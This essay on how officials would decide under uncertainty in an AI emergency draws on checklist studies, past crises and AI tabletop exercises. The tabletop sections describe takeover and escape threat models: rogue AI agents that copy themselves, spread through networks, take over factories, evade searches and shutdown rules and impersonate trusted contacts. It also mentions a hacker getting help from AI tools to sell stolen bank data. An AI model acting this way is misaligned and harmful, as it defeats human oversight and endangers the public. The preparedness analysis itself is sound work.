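Parts of the emergency would be more familiar to network engineers, who isolate machines during ordinary outages and break-ins and soon find out whether the traffic has stopped and which services have failed. Their judgement about how to cut off a data centre without bringing down a hospital's records is probably worth trusting. But they have had no such practice in judging whether a capable AI system has already copied itself somewhere else.

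Evacuation is similar. Police and fire services have moved people away from floods and chemical leaks many times. If an AI system caused a leak at a chemical plant, the gas would spread as it does after any other accident, and an experienced commander would know how far to clear the streets. That experience would not help the commander much in judging whether the system was about to cause a second leak at another plant.

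Public warnings are a harder case because emergency managers, though they send them often, can rarely tell what would have happened without them. In a storm, they can at least tell people to do something they understand, such as stay indoors. Officials could borrow the wording of existing fraud warnings if an AI system were impersonating bank staff by phone, but they might have no useful instruction to give if they knew only that a model was out of control.

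Officials therefore need to ask narrower questions than "How bad is this?" They can rely on an engineer to decide how to isolate a system while treating the same engineer's feeling about what the AI will do next as a guess.

### Tests of checklists

A checklist might help people who meet a type of crisis too rarely to develop an instinct for it. Arriaga and colleagues tested this idea in *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists* (2013), using operating-room crises such as cardiac arrest and massive bleeding. These are common across a large hospital, but an individual surgeon or nurse may seldom see one. Seventeen teams from three institutions worked through 106 simulated crises, each team handling a randomly chosen half of its crises with checklists and the rest from memory. Teams missed 23% of the recommended steps when working from memory and 6% with checklists, according to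 *Checklists help improve handling of surgical crises* (2013).

The checklists very probably caused the improvement, because the same teams worked with and without them and the assignment was random. However, the researchers measured whether teams followed the recommended steps, which are the steps a crisis checklist lists, and could not measure whether more patients would have lived. The study's leader, the surgeon Atul Gawande, had already written *The Checklist Manifesto*, according to Becker's ASC's *study surgical checklists improve safety in OR crises*.

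The evidence on real patients comes from a different kind of checklist, which surgical teams go through at every operation, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The World Health Organization's version has 19 items. Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced it at eight hospitals around the world and compared patients treated before and after. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate fell from 11% to 7%. Hospitals in many countries then adopted the checklist.

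In July 2010 Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist, which let researchers study the effect of checklists across a whole health system. In *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), Urbach and colleagues compared the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months afterwards. The study covered 101 hospitals, with 109,341 operations before and 106,370 after, according to Fierce Healthcare's *surgical safety checklists may not improve patient outcomes after all*. The death rate, adjusted for differences between patients, went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Complications did not fall significantly either.

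These figures are consistent with a small benefit. If the drop in the death rate was real, it amounts to about 60 fewer deaths in the second period. But with more than 200,000 operations in the study, Urbach and colleagues would almost certainly have noticed if deaths had halved, as they nearly did in the earlier study.

One possible explanation is that staff in Ontario filled in the form without changing how they worked. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* reports that Lucian Leape, a patient-safety expert at Harvard, doubted the hospitals' own reports of full compliance. Some other research fits this explanation. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* describes a study in which patients did better when staff had completed the whole checklist than when they had completed part of it or none. But staff are more likely to skip items in a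 rushed operation on a very sick patient, which could also explain the difference. In another study, a hospital team combined the checklist with training in teamwork. The rate of adverse events was 23.6% in earlier cases, 15.9% with training alone and 8.2% when the team also used the checklist, so on these figures half of the improvement came from the training.

The first study may also have overestimated the benefit. Haynes and colleagues had no comparison group, so they could not rule out the effects of other improvements made at the same time, or of staff knowing that researchers were watching. Their hospitals also started with about twice Ontario's death rate, which left more room for improvement. The Ontario study had no comparison group either, and three months may be too short for new habits to form. *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan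 and colleagues, 2014) includes both explanations in its subtitle, "Overpromised or Underdelivered?", and both are probably partly right.

A checklist for an AI emergency would be closer to the one in the simulated crises, because people would take it out only when something had gone wrong. But doctors have treated so many cardiac arrests that they know which steps help, and they need the checklist only as a reminder. Nobody yet knows the right steps for the unfamiliar parts of an AI emergency, so a checklist for those would make people follow somebody's guess more closely. It should be more useful for steps that are sensible in almost any technical emergency and easy to forget, such as saving the system's logs before switching it off. The Ontario results suggest that handing out the list is not enough and staff would need to rehearse with it.

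### Rules with only a few questions

There is also a good case for letting rules replace part of an expert's judgement when the cues are weak. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared experts' predictions with those of a formula or a fixed rule. The rules were more accurate in 63 studies and about equal in 65, and the experts won in only 8. A rule's main advantage is that it always gives the same answer for the same facts, while experts often contradict themselves.

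Most such formulas need a computer or at least some arithmetic, but a fast-and-frugal tree needs neither. It is a short list of yes-or-no questions in a fixed order. At least one answer to each question leads straight to a decision, so the user may finish after one question. The designer can choose which mistake the tree will make more often. If most of the early answers lead to "safe", the tree will raise few false alarms but miss more real threats, and if they lead to "dangerous", the reverse is true.

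Keller and Katsikopoulos (2016) designed a decision tree for soldiers at military checkpoints in Afghanistan, who had seconds to decide whether an approaching car held civilians or a suicide bomber. The soldiers first count the people in the car and, if there is more than one, treat them as civilians. If a lone driver does not slow down or stop, they treat the car as a threat. If the driver does, they look for a further sign of danger, such as an intelligence warning about a similar car, and treat the driver as a civilian if they find none.

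The researchers then applied the tree to more than a thousand incidents that soldiers had reported, and estimated that it would have reduced civilian casualties by roughly 60%. Only a tiny share of these incidents were real suicide attacks, so the test is much better evidence of how many civilians the tree would spare than of how many bombers it would miss. Because the test used old records, it also doesn't show what would happen if attackers learned the rule and put a passenger in the car.

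The test was possible because soldiers had repeatedly met the same kind of situation, had written down the same few facts each time, and usually found out afterwards who was in the car. Kahneman and Klein list similar requirements for replacing human judgement with a formula. The designers must know which facts matter and have a reliable measure of success and a body of similar cases. The benefit must justify the cost of building the formula, and conditions must be unlikely to change so much that it goes out of date.

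A tree for deciding whether to shut down a frontier model would fail most of these tests. There are few serious AI incidents to learn from, and they differ in the kind of model, the cause and the harm. It is also hard to say afterwards which decisions were right. When the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, nothing that happened later could show what would have happened without the restriction. A rule based on one year's models might not suit the next year's. An AI system that had read the rule could also try to avoid triggering it, as a bomber might by bringing a passenger.

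Some smaller decisions have enough past cases to test a simple rule. Suppose a company wants its night staff to know when they may disconnect a computer without waking a manager. Under a hypothetical decision tree, staff could first check whether the computer is sending data to an unknown address. If it isn't, they leave it connected. If it is, they check whether patients' care or safety equipment depends on the computer. If so, they call the manager, and if not, they disconnect it. The company could test this tree on several years of its own security records, counting how often it would have cut off a healthy machine or left a hacked one running. Staff could then use it for the same narrow decision in an AI emergency, but it would have been tested only against human intruders and ordinary malicious software, and an AI system might hide its traffic better.

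## What officials reached for in past crises

A minister facing a first AI emergency will have neither long practice nor a tested rule. A common claim is that leaders in this position fall back on something simple they already have, such as a rule of thumb, a plan or the memory of an earlier crisis. Four past crises left enough records to check this claim roughly: the 2008 financial crisis, the arrival of Covid-19 in Britain, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the 1965 escalation in Vietnam.

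### A rule, a memo and a bill in 2008

Central bankers had the oldest framework. In *Lombard Street* (1873), the journalist Walter Bagehot advised a central bank facing a panic to lend freely, at a high interest rate, to anyone with good collateral. A sound bank can fail in a panic because it has lent out its depositors' money and cannot get it back in a day. A loan keeps the bank open until the panic ends. But a bank whose debts exceed what it owns will still be insolvent after the loan.

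The US Federal Reserve took broadly this approach when the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008. It financed the bank's sale to J. P. Morgan and began lending to other securities firms. Swagel, who was the Treasury's assistant secretary for economic policy at the time, recalls in *The Financial Crisis* (2009) that the department thought this had removed the risk of another sudden collapse for lack of cash.

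The deeper problem was a shortage of capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. Loans cannot replace capital. Money and Banking's *Financial crisis the endgame* applies this to Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that failed on 15 September. Falling house prices had left many firms in a similar state, so lending to one widely believed to be bankrupt would have cast doubt on the others.

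Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve's chairman, had a second framework. As an academic, he had argued in 1983 that bank failures deepened the Great Depression because the banks' knowledge of which borrowers were reliable disappeared with them. On this view, the government should try to save the banking system as a whole, even if that takes more than loans.

Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson was thinking of 1998, when Russia defaulted and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed. A group of private banks rescued the fund at the Federal Reserve's urging. Paulson's first remedy, in 2007, also relied on private banks. The Treasury encouraged three large ones to set up a fund of more than $75 billion to buy assets from troubled investment vehicles. Jester, Nason and Norton (2018), who all worked on the Treasury's response to the financial crisis, recall in *Bank Capital, Phase 1* that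 the banks disagreed over prices and the fund never started.

After Bear Stearns collapsed, Swagel and a colleague, Neel Kashkari, wrote the memo that became known as "Break the Glass". It went through more than a dozen drafts in March and April 2008 and listed four ways to help banks short of capital: buy their bad mortgage assets, insure those assets, buy shares in the banks, or refinance risky mortgages with a government guarantee. They had in mind a $500 billion fund. In April, according to Bank Director's *Break the Glass*, Paulson took them to Bernanke's office to present the plan. The Treasury did not ask Congress for the money then because it saw no chance of approval until the financial system was close to collapse.

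The September bill was separate from the memo. On 17 September Paulson told staff that any plan had to be simple and overwhelming and have the explicit approval of Congress. The next evening he and Bernanke asked congressional leaders for $700 billion, and on 20 September the Treasury sent Congress a three-page proposal. It concentrated on one of the memo's four options, buying mortgage-related assets, and barred any court from reviewing the secretary's decisions, which caused an uproar. The Treasury had only a list of options from the spring, and accounts that merge the memo and the bill give the mistaken impression that it already had a finished law.

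Paulson had preferred buying banks' bad assets since the spring, partly because buying bank shares looked like nationalisation. But asset purchases were too slow. The Treasury would have had to choose among more than 20,000 mortgage-backed securities, and advisers thought even small test auctions would probably wait until December. Buying shares also did more for the same money. Jester and colleagues estimated that each dollar of new capital would let a bank lend $8 to $12, while a dollar spent on bad assets would remove only a dollar's worth of them.

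The House of Representatives rejected the bill on 29 September, and share prices fell almost 9% that day. Calomiris and Khan (2015), in *An Assessment of TARP Assistance to Financial Institutions*, say the market's reaction weakened some of the resistance in Congress. Congress passed a longer version on 3 October. Ten days later, Paulson told the heads of the nine largest banks that the government would buy shares in their banks instead. Staff had written most of the terms in four days.

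Officials could switch because the memo had already listed the alternative and the final law let the secretary buy any financial instrument needed to stabilise the markets. They also had outside advice. Brookings' *Making the Rescue Package Work*, written soon after the law passed, discussed how to keep bank owners from abusing a share-purchase programme.

The insiders' accounts differ on when Paulson changed course. Swagel places the change after the law passed. Jester and colleagues say that Bernanke and Treasury staff had already persuaded Paulson during the negotiations, and that Paulson told President Bush the government would probably have to buy shares. Swagel maintains that Congress would have rejected an open request to buy shares. Nobody can test this claim, and Swagel admits the account will look defensive.

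### Britain's influenza plan

Britain had a pandemic plan in 2020, but its government did not use it. According to *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the country's Covid-19 inquiry, the Department of Health published the plan in 2011, after a swine flu pandemic. Officials thought the plan would also work for other respiratory diseases, and summed this up as "ready for flu, ready for anything".

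The UK's planners assumed that nobody could stop a new virus from spreading. They prepared for an outbreak in which half the population fell ill and 2.5% of those people died, which would have killed up to 837,500 people at Britain's 2020 population. They aimed to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in the first 15 weeks, but the plan included little about preventing them. BBC News' *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic* adds that because the planners were preparing for flu, they hoped to have vaccines quickly and to use antiviral drugs in the meantime.

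The health service had a better tool in its programme for rare and dangerous infections, which routinely tested patients, traced their contacts and isolated them. But that programme ran separately from the influenza plan, and nobody had prepared to test, trace and isolate across a whole population.

When Covid-19 arrived, the government neither applied nor adapted the plan, according to a statement by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). On 23 March 2020 it ordered people to stay at home. The plan had relied on voluntary advice and did not mention a lockdown. George Osborne, a former finance minister, told the inquiry that nobody had thought a lockdown possible until China imposed one that year. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse called lockdown "an ad hoc public health intervention contrived in real time", with no guidelines for when to begin.

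Officials abandoned the framework they had, which counts against the simplest version of the claim, but they still lost time. In *Module 2 Report*, Hallett calls February 2020 "a lost month" and finds that all four of the UK's governments relied partly on misleading assurances that the country was prepared. Evidence to the inquiry suggested that locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England by 48%, or about 23,000, up to 1 July. That figure is a counterfactual estimate, so it is much less certain than the finding that there was no plan for a lockdown.

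Officials had also not updated the influenza plan since 2011, so it included no lessons from later outbreaks of Ebola and MERS or from the pandemic exercises held since. Patrick Vallance, the government's former chief scientific adviser, suggested giving such documents an expiry date.

The health department's most senior civil servant told the inquiry that the department had been "overreliant on plans" and now wanted flexible capabilities. This is close to Winter and Bullock's advice on AI. Hallett agrees on the need for such capabilities but still wants written guidance for a wide range of scenarios. A large testing system would have helped in 2020 whatever the virus, but someone would still have had to decide when to close the schools.

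### Old proposals and a familiar enemy in 2001

The attacks of 11 September 2001 opened a policy window, a short period after an event when laws can pass that could not before. President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days later. Much of the act came from existing proposals. In 1996, for example, Congress had refused to make it easier for investigators to use roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect from one phone to another. The Patriot Act extended these wiretaps to foreign intelligence cases. Early in 2001, a commission led by former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman had recommended a homeland security agency, and Congress created a similar department in November 2002.

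The speed of these measures is little evidence of whether they suited the problem. The 9/11 Commission found in 2004 that agencies had failed to share and act on information they already had. Wider wiretapping alone would not have fixed that, although the Patriot Act also removed some barriers to sharing.

The CIA had a more suitable plan. In December 2000, its officers had proposed more support for the Afghan groups fighting the Taliban, who were sheltering al-Qaeda. A CIA team was in Afghanistan to work with those groups about two weeks after the September 11 attacks.

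Some officials turned their attention to Iraq, which the United States had fought in 1991 and had treated as a threat ever since. An aide's notes from the afternoon of the attacks show Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld asking whether the evidence was good enough to strike Saddam Hussein as well as Osama bin Laden. The next day Bush asked Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism chief, to look for an Iraqi connection. Clarke's office found no compelling case, and the commission later found no evidence that Iraq had helped al-Qaeda attack the United States.

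But Bush put Iraq aside that month and attacked Afghanistan first. The invasion of Iraq came 18 months later, so it was not a snap decision made in the first days. Officials had time to check the idea and kept returning to it.

### Three comparisons in Vietnam

By 1965 South Vietnam was losing to communist forces, and President Lyndon Johnson had to decide whether to bomb the North and send American troops. *Analogies at War* (Khong, 1992) examines whether the historical comparisons leaders made in such debates shaped their choices or only helped justify them. Khong draws on declassified documents and interviews with senior officials, and concludes that three comparisons can account for the government's choices.

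In this theory, an analogy helps a leader identify what kind of situation they face, see what is at stake and find a possible response. It also helps them judge whether that response would succeed, whether it is morally right and what dangers it carries.

Korea was the most influential comparison in decisions about Vietnam. North Korea had invaded the South in 1950, and American troops had saved the South with heavy casualties. Dean Rusk, Johnson's secretary of state, had overseen Far East affairs at the State Department when that war began. The comparison made Vietnam look like a case of outside aggression that American force could stop. But China had entered the Korean War when US troops advanced towards its border. The comparison therefore gave officials reasons to reject both withdrawal and an all-out attack on North Vietnam. That left gradual escalation, which Johnson chose. One reviewer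 found the book's evidence most compelling on how comparisons led officials to reject options.

Henry Cabot Lodge drew the same lesson from the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. At a White House meeting in July 1965, Lodge, who was about to return to Saigon as ambassador, compared staying out of Vietnam to the West's indolence at Munich. The comparison implied that staying out could lead to a world war, not just the loss of one small country.

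George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, argued that the French army's defeat by Vietnamese communists at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 suggested that the United States would lose too. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, replied in a memo that the French had been fighting an unpopular colonial war and that the Americans' position was different. The differences were real but did not show that the Americans would win.

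*From the Korean to the Vietnam Wars* (2011) agrees that Korea shaped both the decision to intervene in Vietnam and the military options considered. It argues that officials correctly understood Korea as a war directed by the major communist powers, but mistakenly applied that lesson to Vietnam, where the conflict had local roots. Leaders can therefore remember an earlier crisis accurately and still be misled by it. According to the psychological research that *Analogies at War* draws on, people tend to choose comparisons for their surface similarities and keep them despite contrary evidence.

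Khong's evidence is strong for a historical case, because officials made the same comparisons in private papers as in public. But it is not conclusive, since officials also try to win arguments in private, and a president who feared losing an election over Vietnam might have escalated without thinking of Korea.

### Checking a comparison before using it

The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May turned their Harvard course on using history in government into a book, *Thinking in Time* (1986). They expected leaders to keep making comparisons, so they recommended a few quick steps on paper. Staff first sort their information into what is known, what is unclear and what they presume. Whenever someone mentions an earlier crisis, staff write down how it is like the present one and how it differs.

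Ball had done something similar in October 1964, in a long memo with a section on why South Vietnam was not Korea. For example, the United Nations had backed the defence of South Korea, which had a stable government. The Korean War had also begun with an open invasion, while much of the fighting in South Vietnam was an insurgency. The memo did not change the policy. Ball's colleagues had already committed to the opposite view, so a list of differences is probably more likely to influence policy if staff write it before leaders have taken sides.

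Neustadt and May add a question from the swine flu scare of 1976. A soldier had died at an army base in New Jersey, and health officials were comparing the virus to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. Russell Alexander, a public health professor on an advisory panel, asked what new information would make the panel change its mind about preparing to vaccinate the whole country. Nobody followed up on his question. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came, and stopped after reports that some recipients had developed a rare form of paralysis.

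Alexander's question is a practical way to find a fact with high value of information. If the panel had agreed, for example, that several months without a second outbreak would be a reason to stockpile the vaccine and wait, officials would have known what to watch for and when to change course.

### How far the cases support the claim

Writers choose famous crises, including these four, after they know how the crises ended. A crisis in which officials ignored their plans and did well is unlikely to become a well-known case. Unused plans also seldom leave a record. The Treasury is unusual because its former officials described some of its unused plans. In 2006 its staff considered possibilities including terrorist attacks, power blackouts, natural disasters, a government default, an energy price shock and the failure of a large financial firm. Counting only the preparations that matched the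 2008 crisis would greatly overstate the department's foresight.

The claim is also hard to disprove. Almost any response resembles something earlier, so a researcher who looks for a precedent will usually find one. To test the claim fairly, a researcher would list the plans and comparisons available to leaders before many crises, then count how often leaders used them.

The sources also differ in quality. Both Swagel and Jester et al. were describing their own decisions. The British inquiry could compel people to hand over documents, and it took more than 200 witness statements for its first report. But its witnesses knew by then that the influenza plan had failed, and the politicians among them had reputations to protect.

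The cases better support a weaker claim, that leaders start with the plans they already have but can drop them if a replacement is available. In 2008 the replacement was already in a Treasury memo and took ten days to launch. In 2020 it came from abroad, and Britain adopted it about two months after China set the example. An AI emergency that unfolds over hours might leave no time for either kind of switch.

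### Four comparisons for an AI emergency

Officials who have never dealt with an AI emergency would probably compare it to another kind of crisis. Their first comparison may depend on where they work, since officials at a cybersecurity agency and a central bank have different crises in mind.

The most obvious comparison for an AI emergency is a cyberattack. Officials who treated it as one would first isolate the affected networks, preserve the evidence and look for whoever broke in. That response suits a criminal group attacking companies with a stolen model. It works less well when many people are misusing a popular model at once, because repairing each victim's systems doesn't stop the next attack. Investigators may also keep a break-in quiet to avoid alerting the intruder, but other companies using the same model would need an immediate warning. Thinking of the emergency as a cyberattack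 also encourages leaders to look for a responsible country when there may not be one.

Officials who treat an AI emergency like a nuclear accident will want to shut down the site, clear the surrounding area and send for the operator's engineers. This approach suits a closed model that runs in a few known data centres, where the developer's staff understand the system best. It would also be sensible to check other models built in the same way, as regulators might check reactors that share a design. But a model can be copied to another country, so officials who shut down the original might wrongly believe that the danger was over. A shutdown may also leave a hospital that relies on the model without a substitute, whereas grid operators keep reserve capacity for the loss of a power station.

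Officials who compared an AI emergency to a pandemic would measure the spread, trace contacts and cut connections early. That could help against a model that copies itself. But software can spread across the world in minutes, so contact tracing by phone would be far too slow. A capable AI system might also evade the search on purpose, which a virus can't do. Officials with 2020 in mind might also overreact, planning for months of restrictions that nobody needs. Covid-19 vaccines took most of a year to arrive, but engineers can sometimes send out a software fix within a day.

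In a bank run, officials first try to calm people. The government guarantees deposits, the central bank lends, and the banks stay open. A believable guarantee can end the run because depositors who trust it stop withdrawing their money. The same response would make sense if an AI failure had interrupted payments and frightened customers were emptying their accounts, but announcing that an AI model is under control does not change how the model behaves. Officials could also repeat the early mistake of 2008 by treating a deep fault as a temporary one. Extra computers will help an overloaded payment system, but if the AI running it is approving false payments, the added capacity will only let it approve more of them.

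Neustadt and May's method can help to catch such errors. Suppose that AI agents at six hospitals cancel their drug orders within the same hour, and the health minister's first thought is a cyberattack. Staff could fill in a table like this one for the invented case:

| Known | Unclear | Presumed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents at six hospitals cancelled orders within an hour | Whether other hospitals have the same problem | Someone is attacking the hospitals |
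| All six agents run on the same model | Whether anyone told the agents to cancel | The agents will cancel more orders |

The case resembles a cyberattack because several hospitals are in trouble at once, but it differs because the agents used their normal accounts and nobody has found a break-in. Staff could then ask Alexander's question about the presumed attack. If the developer had updated the model that morning, a faulty update would become a more likely explanation, and staff could check this with one phone call. In the meantime, pharmacists could suspend the agents' power to cancel orders and replace urgent cancelled orders by hand. This is a no-regret action, meaning it is worth taking whatever caused the crisis.

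## What officials asked for in AI crisis exercises

A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which participants play decision-makers facing an invented crisis. It lets staff practise with colleagues who disagree about what to do next, which sorting facts on paper does not. Apart from the real incidents of 2026, such exercises are the best available record of what officials would want to know in an AI emergency.

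### The "Day After" format

Much of the published evidence comes from RAND, which runs a series of exercises on artificial general intelligence (AGI). This is a hypothetical AI that could match people at every intellectual task, though researchers disagree about the exact definition. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) doubt that the US government can prepare for AGI mainly by making policy in advance, because its effects could be very large and nobody knows what form they will take. They expect policy to develop through crises instead, so RAND started the exercises to learn beforehand what officials would need in one.

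RAND based the exercises on its older "Day After" method for defence planning. A session lasts two hours and has ten to sixteen players, who don't need to prepare. In the US sessions on a rogue AI, they played members of the Principals Committee, the group of cabinet-level officials who advise the president on national security. A facilitator played the national security adviser and chaired the meeting.

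An expert first briefs the players on a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's. The players ask questions, discuss the options their staffs have prepared and recommend a response to the president. In the second turn the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they repeat these steps. The facilitator then asks them to look back at their first response. Some groups also discuss what could have prevented the crisis.

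A notetaker records the discussion, and RAND analysts search the notes for key issues, capabilities and playbooks. Key issues are the judgements the players' recommendations depended on. Capabilities are things the players wished the government could do, and playbooks are plans they wished somebody had written. The notetaker records needs that the discussion implies as well as those the players state, so some of the published "requests" are the analysts' interpretation.

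The RAND team had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times by October 2025, according to Girven, one of its members. Players had spent more than 1,400 combined hours in them. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations.

### A cyberattack with an unknown culprit

RAND ran a scenario called Robot Insurgency four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the computers that control water and power supplies. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, services are failing across the United States, and other countries report similar attacks. The government doesn't know who is responsible. It is considering military action against the countries it suspects and a shutdown of digital systems to contain the damage.

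The second turn takes place a week later. Investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun taking over factories. Nobody knows their motives, and they do not communicate.

In all four runs, players discussed who was behind the attack because their response depended on it. If China was responsible, they said, the attack was an act of war, and the United States would have to respond forcefully and get ahead of any Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the government might need a broad international coalition that included China. If an AI was acting on its own, the United States would need China's help quickly to lock down networks before the AI spread further.

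The players thought these responses were incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it for close cooperation against a rogue AI. A wrong guess would also be hard to reverse, since Chinese officials who had just watched American forces mobilise would have little reason to trust a request for help. The same conflict made it valuable to know who or what was behind the fictional attack on a power grid.

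Some of the demand for attribution came from the way RAND designed the exercise. The briefing didn't identify the attacker, and the facilitator invited players to consider who it was. The players' reasons for wanting to know are better evidence than the fact that they asked, because the reasons show how the answer would change the decision.

Players also wanted to know who had made or owned the AI agents and whether the attack was an accident. The maker of an AI system and the person using it can be different, as in a recent campaign against South Korean financial organisations described in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026). According to the security firm CrowdStrike, a hacker from China used tools based on Chinese models, including DeepSeek, to steal the data of tens of thousands of bank customers. The hacker then asked Claude Code, an American product,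 for help finding places to sell the data. Investigators could not work out who was behind the theft just from knowing who developed the models, or whether a government was involved just from knowing the hacker's country.

Because attribution might come too late, the players also looked for no-regret actions. They suggested three:

- strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and of military command and communications
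- isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised
- planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and driverless vehicles.

Some of these steps are safer than others. Making a plan does little harm if it proves unnecessary, but officials would still need to know what runs in a data centre before isolating it.

### What to shut down and whom to call

Players in every run also asked what similar attacks might follow. When they didn't know, they leaned towards more aggressive responses and disruptive preventive steps. An early finding that the attackers had used one particular flaw could therefore help even if it didn't show who the attackers were, because officials could look for other systems with the same flaw and leave the rest running.

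The players didn't know which systems to protect first, so they started with the Department of Homeland Security's existing list of critical infrastructure sectors. Leaders in past crises also started with whatever plan was already available. But the list didn't cover which parts of a sector were most vulnerable or how to take them offline safely.

In all four runs, players doubted that the government could carry out a wide shutdown of vehicles, robots and industrial controls. They wanted to shut down only the most dangerous systems. To do this, officials would need to know which systems are in use and where, and would need cooperation from the companies that make and run them, some of which are abroad. Some players wanted physical shutdown switches built into the machines, because an attacker who controls a machine's software could make it ignore a shutdown command. Two of the groups discussed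 how to introduce such switches and raised concerns about security and civil rights.

Every group also wanted backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care. They wanted a back channel to China, set up before any crisis, so the two governments could discuss a rogue AI and coordinate a response, and they wanted ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage of the chaos. Only one group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so officials would need a separate way to talk that they could trust. Almost everything else the players wanted depends on this, including the back channel, which would be of little use if an AI could impersonate the person at the other end.

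The players were less sure how to fight the AI. They suggested measures ranging from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. They also wanted to understand the AI's motives and psychology so that they could communicate with it. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far. They therefore wanted preparation most of all: people who could quickly analyse an AI and a cyberattack, infrastructure that could survive an attack, and a detailed plan for finding compromised systems and shutting them down.

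In two runs, players agreed that officials would need a clear message for the public but disagreed about its content. Some thought the government might have to ask civilians to help, even by destroying dangerous machines. Others replied that people might destroy equipment the country would need for its recovery. More facts about the AI would only partly settle this argument, because the players also disagreed about how far to trust civilians.

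Fifty people took part in the four runs, and only 17 of them were current or former government officials. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. The groups were also very different from one another:

| Run | Current or former officials | Analysts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 11 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 |

Smith and colleagues did not separate the officials' requests from the analysts'. But attribution, the fear of further attacks, targeted shutdown and the channel to China came up in all four runs, including the one with the fourth group, where everyone was a current or former official. There is weaker evidence that officials would ask for trusted communications or a plan for public messages.

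### European cabinets without triggers

In a later set of exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, knowing the attacker's identity was not enough to decide how to respond. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session in each country. RAND Europe developed the exercises with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. Fifteen to twenty senior officials in each session played members of a cabinet, so these exercises are better evidence of what officials want than most of the Robot Insurgency runs.

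The scenario involved FlowGPT, an invented frontier model whose developer the government funded and publicly supported. Criminals were using it for large-scale cyberattacks. The players knew this from the start but had no agreed triggers for deciding when a wave of attacks had become a national crisis. They spent time debating what they were facing when they could have been responding to it.

A trigger agreed in advance could have shortened that debate. For example, a government might decide that the cabinet will meet if attacks using one model interrupt emergency care at two hospitals on the same day. Ministers would still have to choose a response, but they wouldn't have to argue about whether the event deserved their attention. The time the players lost is only weak evidence of how long ministers would argue in a real crisis, because tabletop exercises encourage discussion and ministers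 taking calls from hospitals might argue less.

The players also had no reliable way to judge how dangerous FlowGPT was. They depended on what its developer chose to tell them, and the developer had reasons to play down the risk. The government had a conflict of interest too. Restricting the model would have meant admitting that its oversight had failed and accepting economic damage to a company it had promoted, so it might not have welcomed even an accurate assessment.

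In the second turn, a competitor released an open-weight model with the same capabilities and few safeguards, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer could no longer stop the attacks. Players therefore needed to know which hospitals, utilities and government offices the attacks could damage most. No national agency had a baseline assessment of this, so the players could not decide whom to help first.

The players' proposals for protecting critical systems ranged from restricting access to the model to staging mock attacks to find weaknesses. They disagreed about whether to share intelligence only with a few trusted allies or more widely, possibly even with adversaries. Wider sharing would help more countries defend themselves, but it could reveal what a government knew. They found international negotiations too slow to help during the crisis and wanted agreements that governments could activate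 quickly.

The European players were more specific about public communication than the Americans. They preferred to give practical information to the organisations most at risk rather than issue a broad warning or say nothing. They also thought governments could demand information from AI developers in return for funding them and buying their products. But governments would have to demand this when signing the contract, and one that had not would start the crisis with little leverage.

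In April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, a US research organisation, ran another exercise in Washington, on a possible loss of control over AI. Participants played parts such as the CIA, the State Department and China, and received ambiguous intelligence about an incident at a frontier AI company. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) reports that the scenario later included signs of foreign interference and the possibility that China had discovered AGI. The teams struggled to verify the intelligence, contain the danger and choose a proportionate response.

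One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these events, and doubted that anyone could write one covering them all. His view is close to the argument for building general capacity instead of detailed playbooks. But the European players asked for triggers, so officials can also want specific guidance, even if it covers only the first few decisions.

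### An engineered virus and a race for AGI

In RAND's Viral Uplift scenario, a virus designed with AI is accidentally released and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), whose report is also part of *Infinite Potential*, describe ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior officials, analysts and subject specialists. The study was considerably larger than Robot Insurgency.

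The players' recommendations depended partly on whether they saw AI as a "force multiplier" or a "game changer" for biological threats. They also debated whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people likely to misuse them, and worried that restrictions would slow useful science and business. The two questions are probably connected. If AI mainly speeds up work that trained biologists could already do, officials can start by watching a fairly small number of people and laboratories. If it lets beginners do the same work, there will be too many people to watch, and the case for restricting the models becomes much stronger.

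Their highest priority, though, was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would help hospitals and laboratories detect an unusual disease quickly whether it came from an AI-assisted laboratory or an animal. The players also wanted better intelligence about who was trying to acquire such weapons, which early detection of an outbreak cannot provide.

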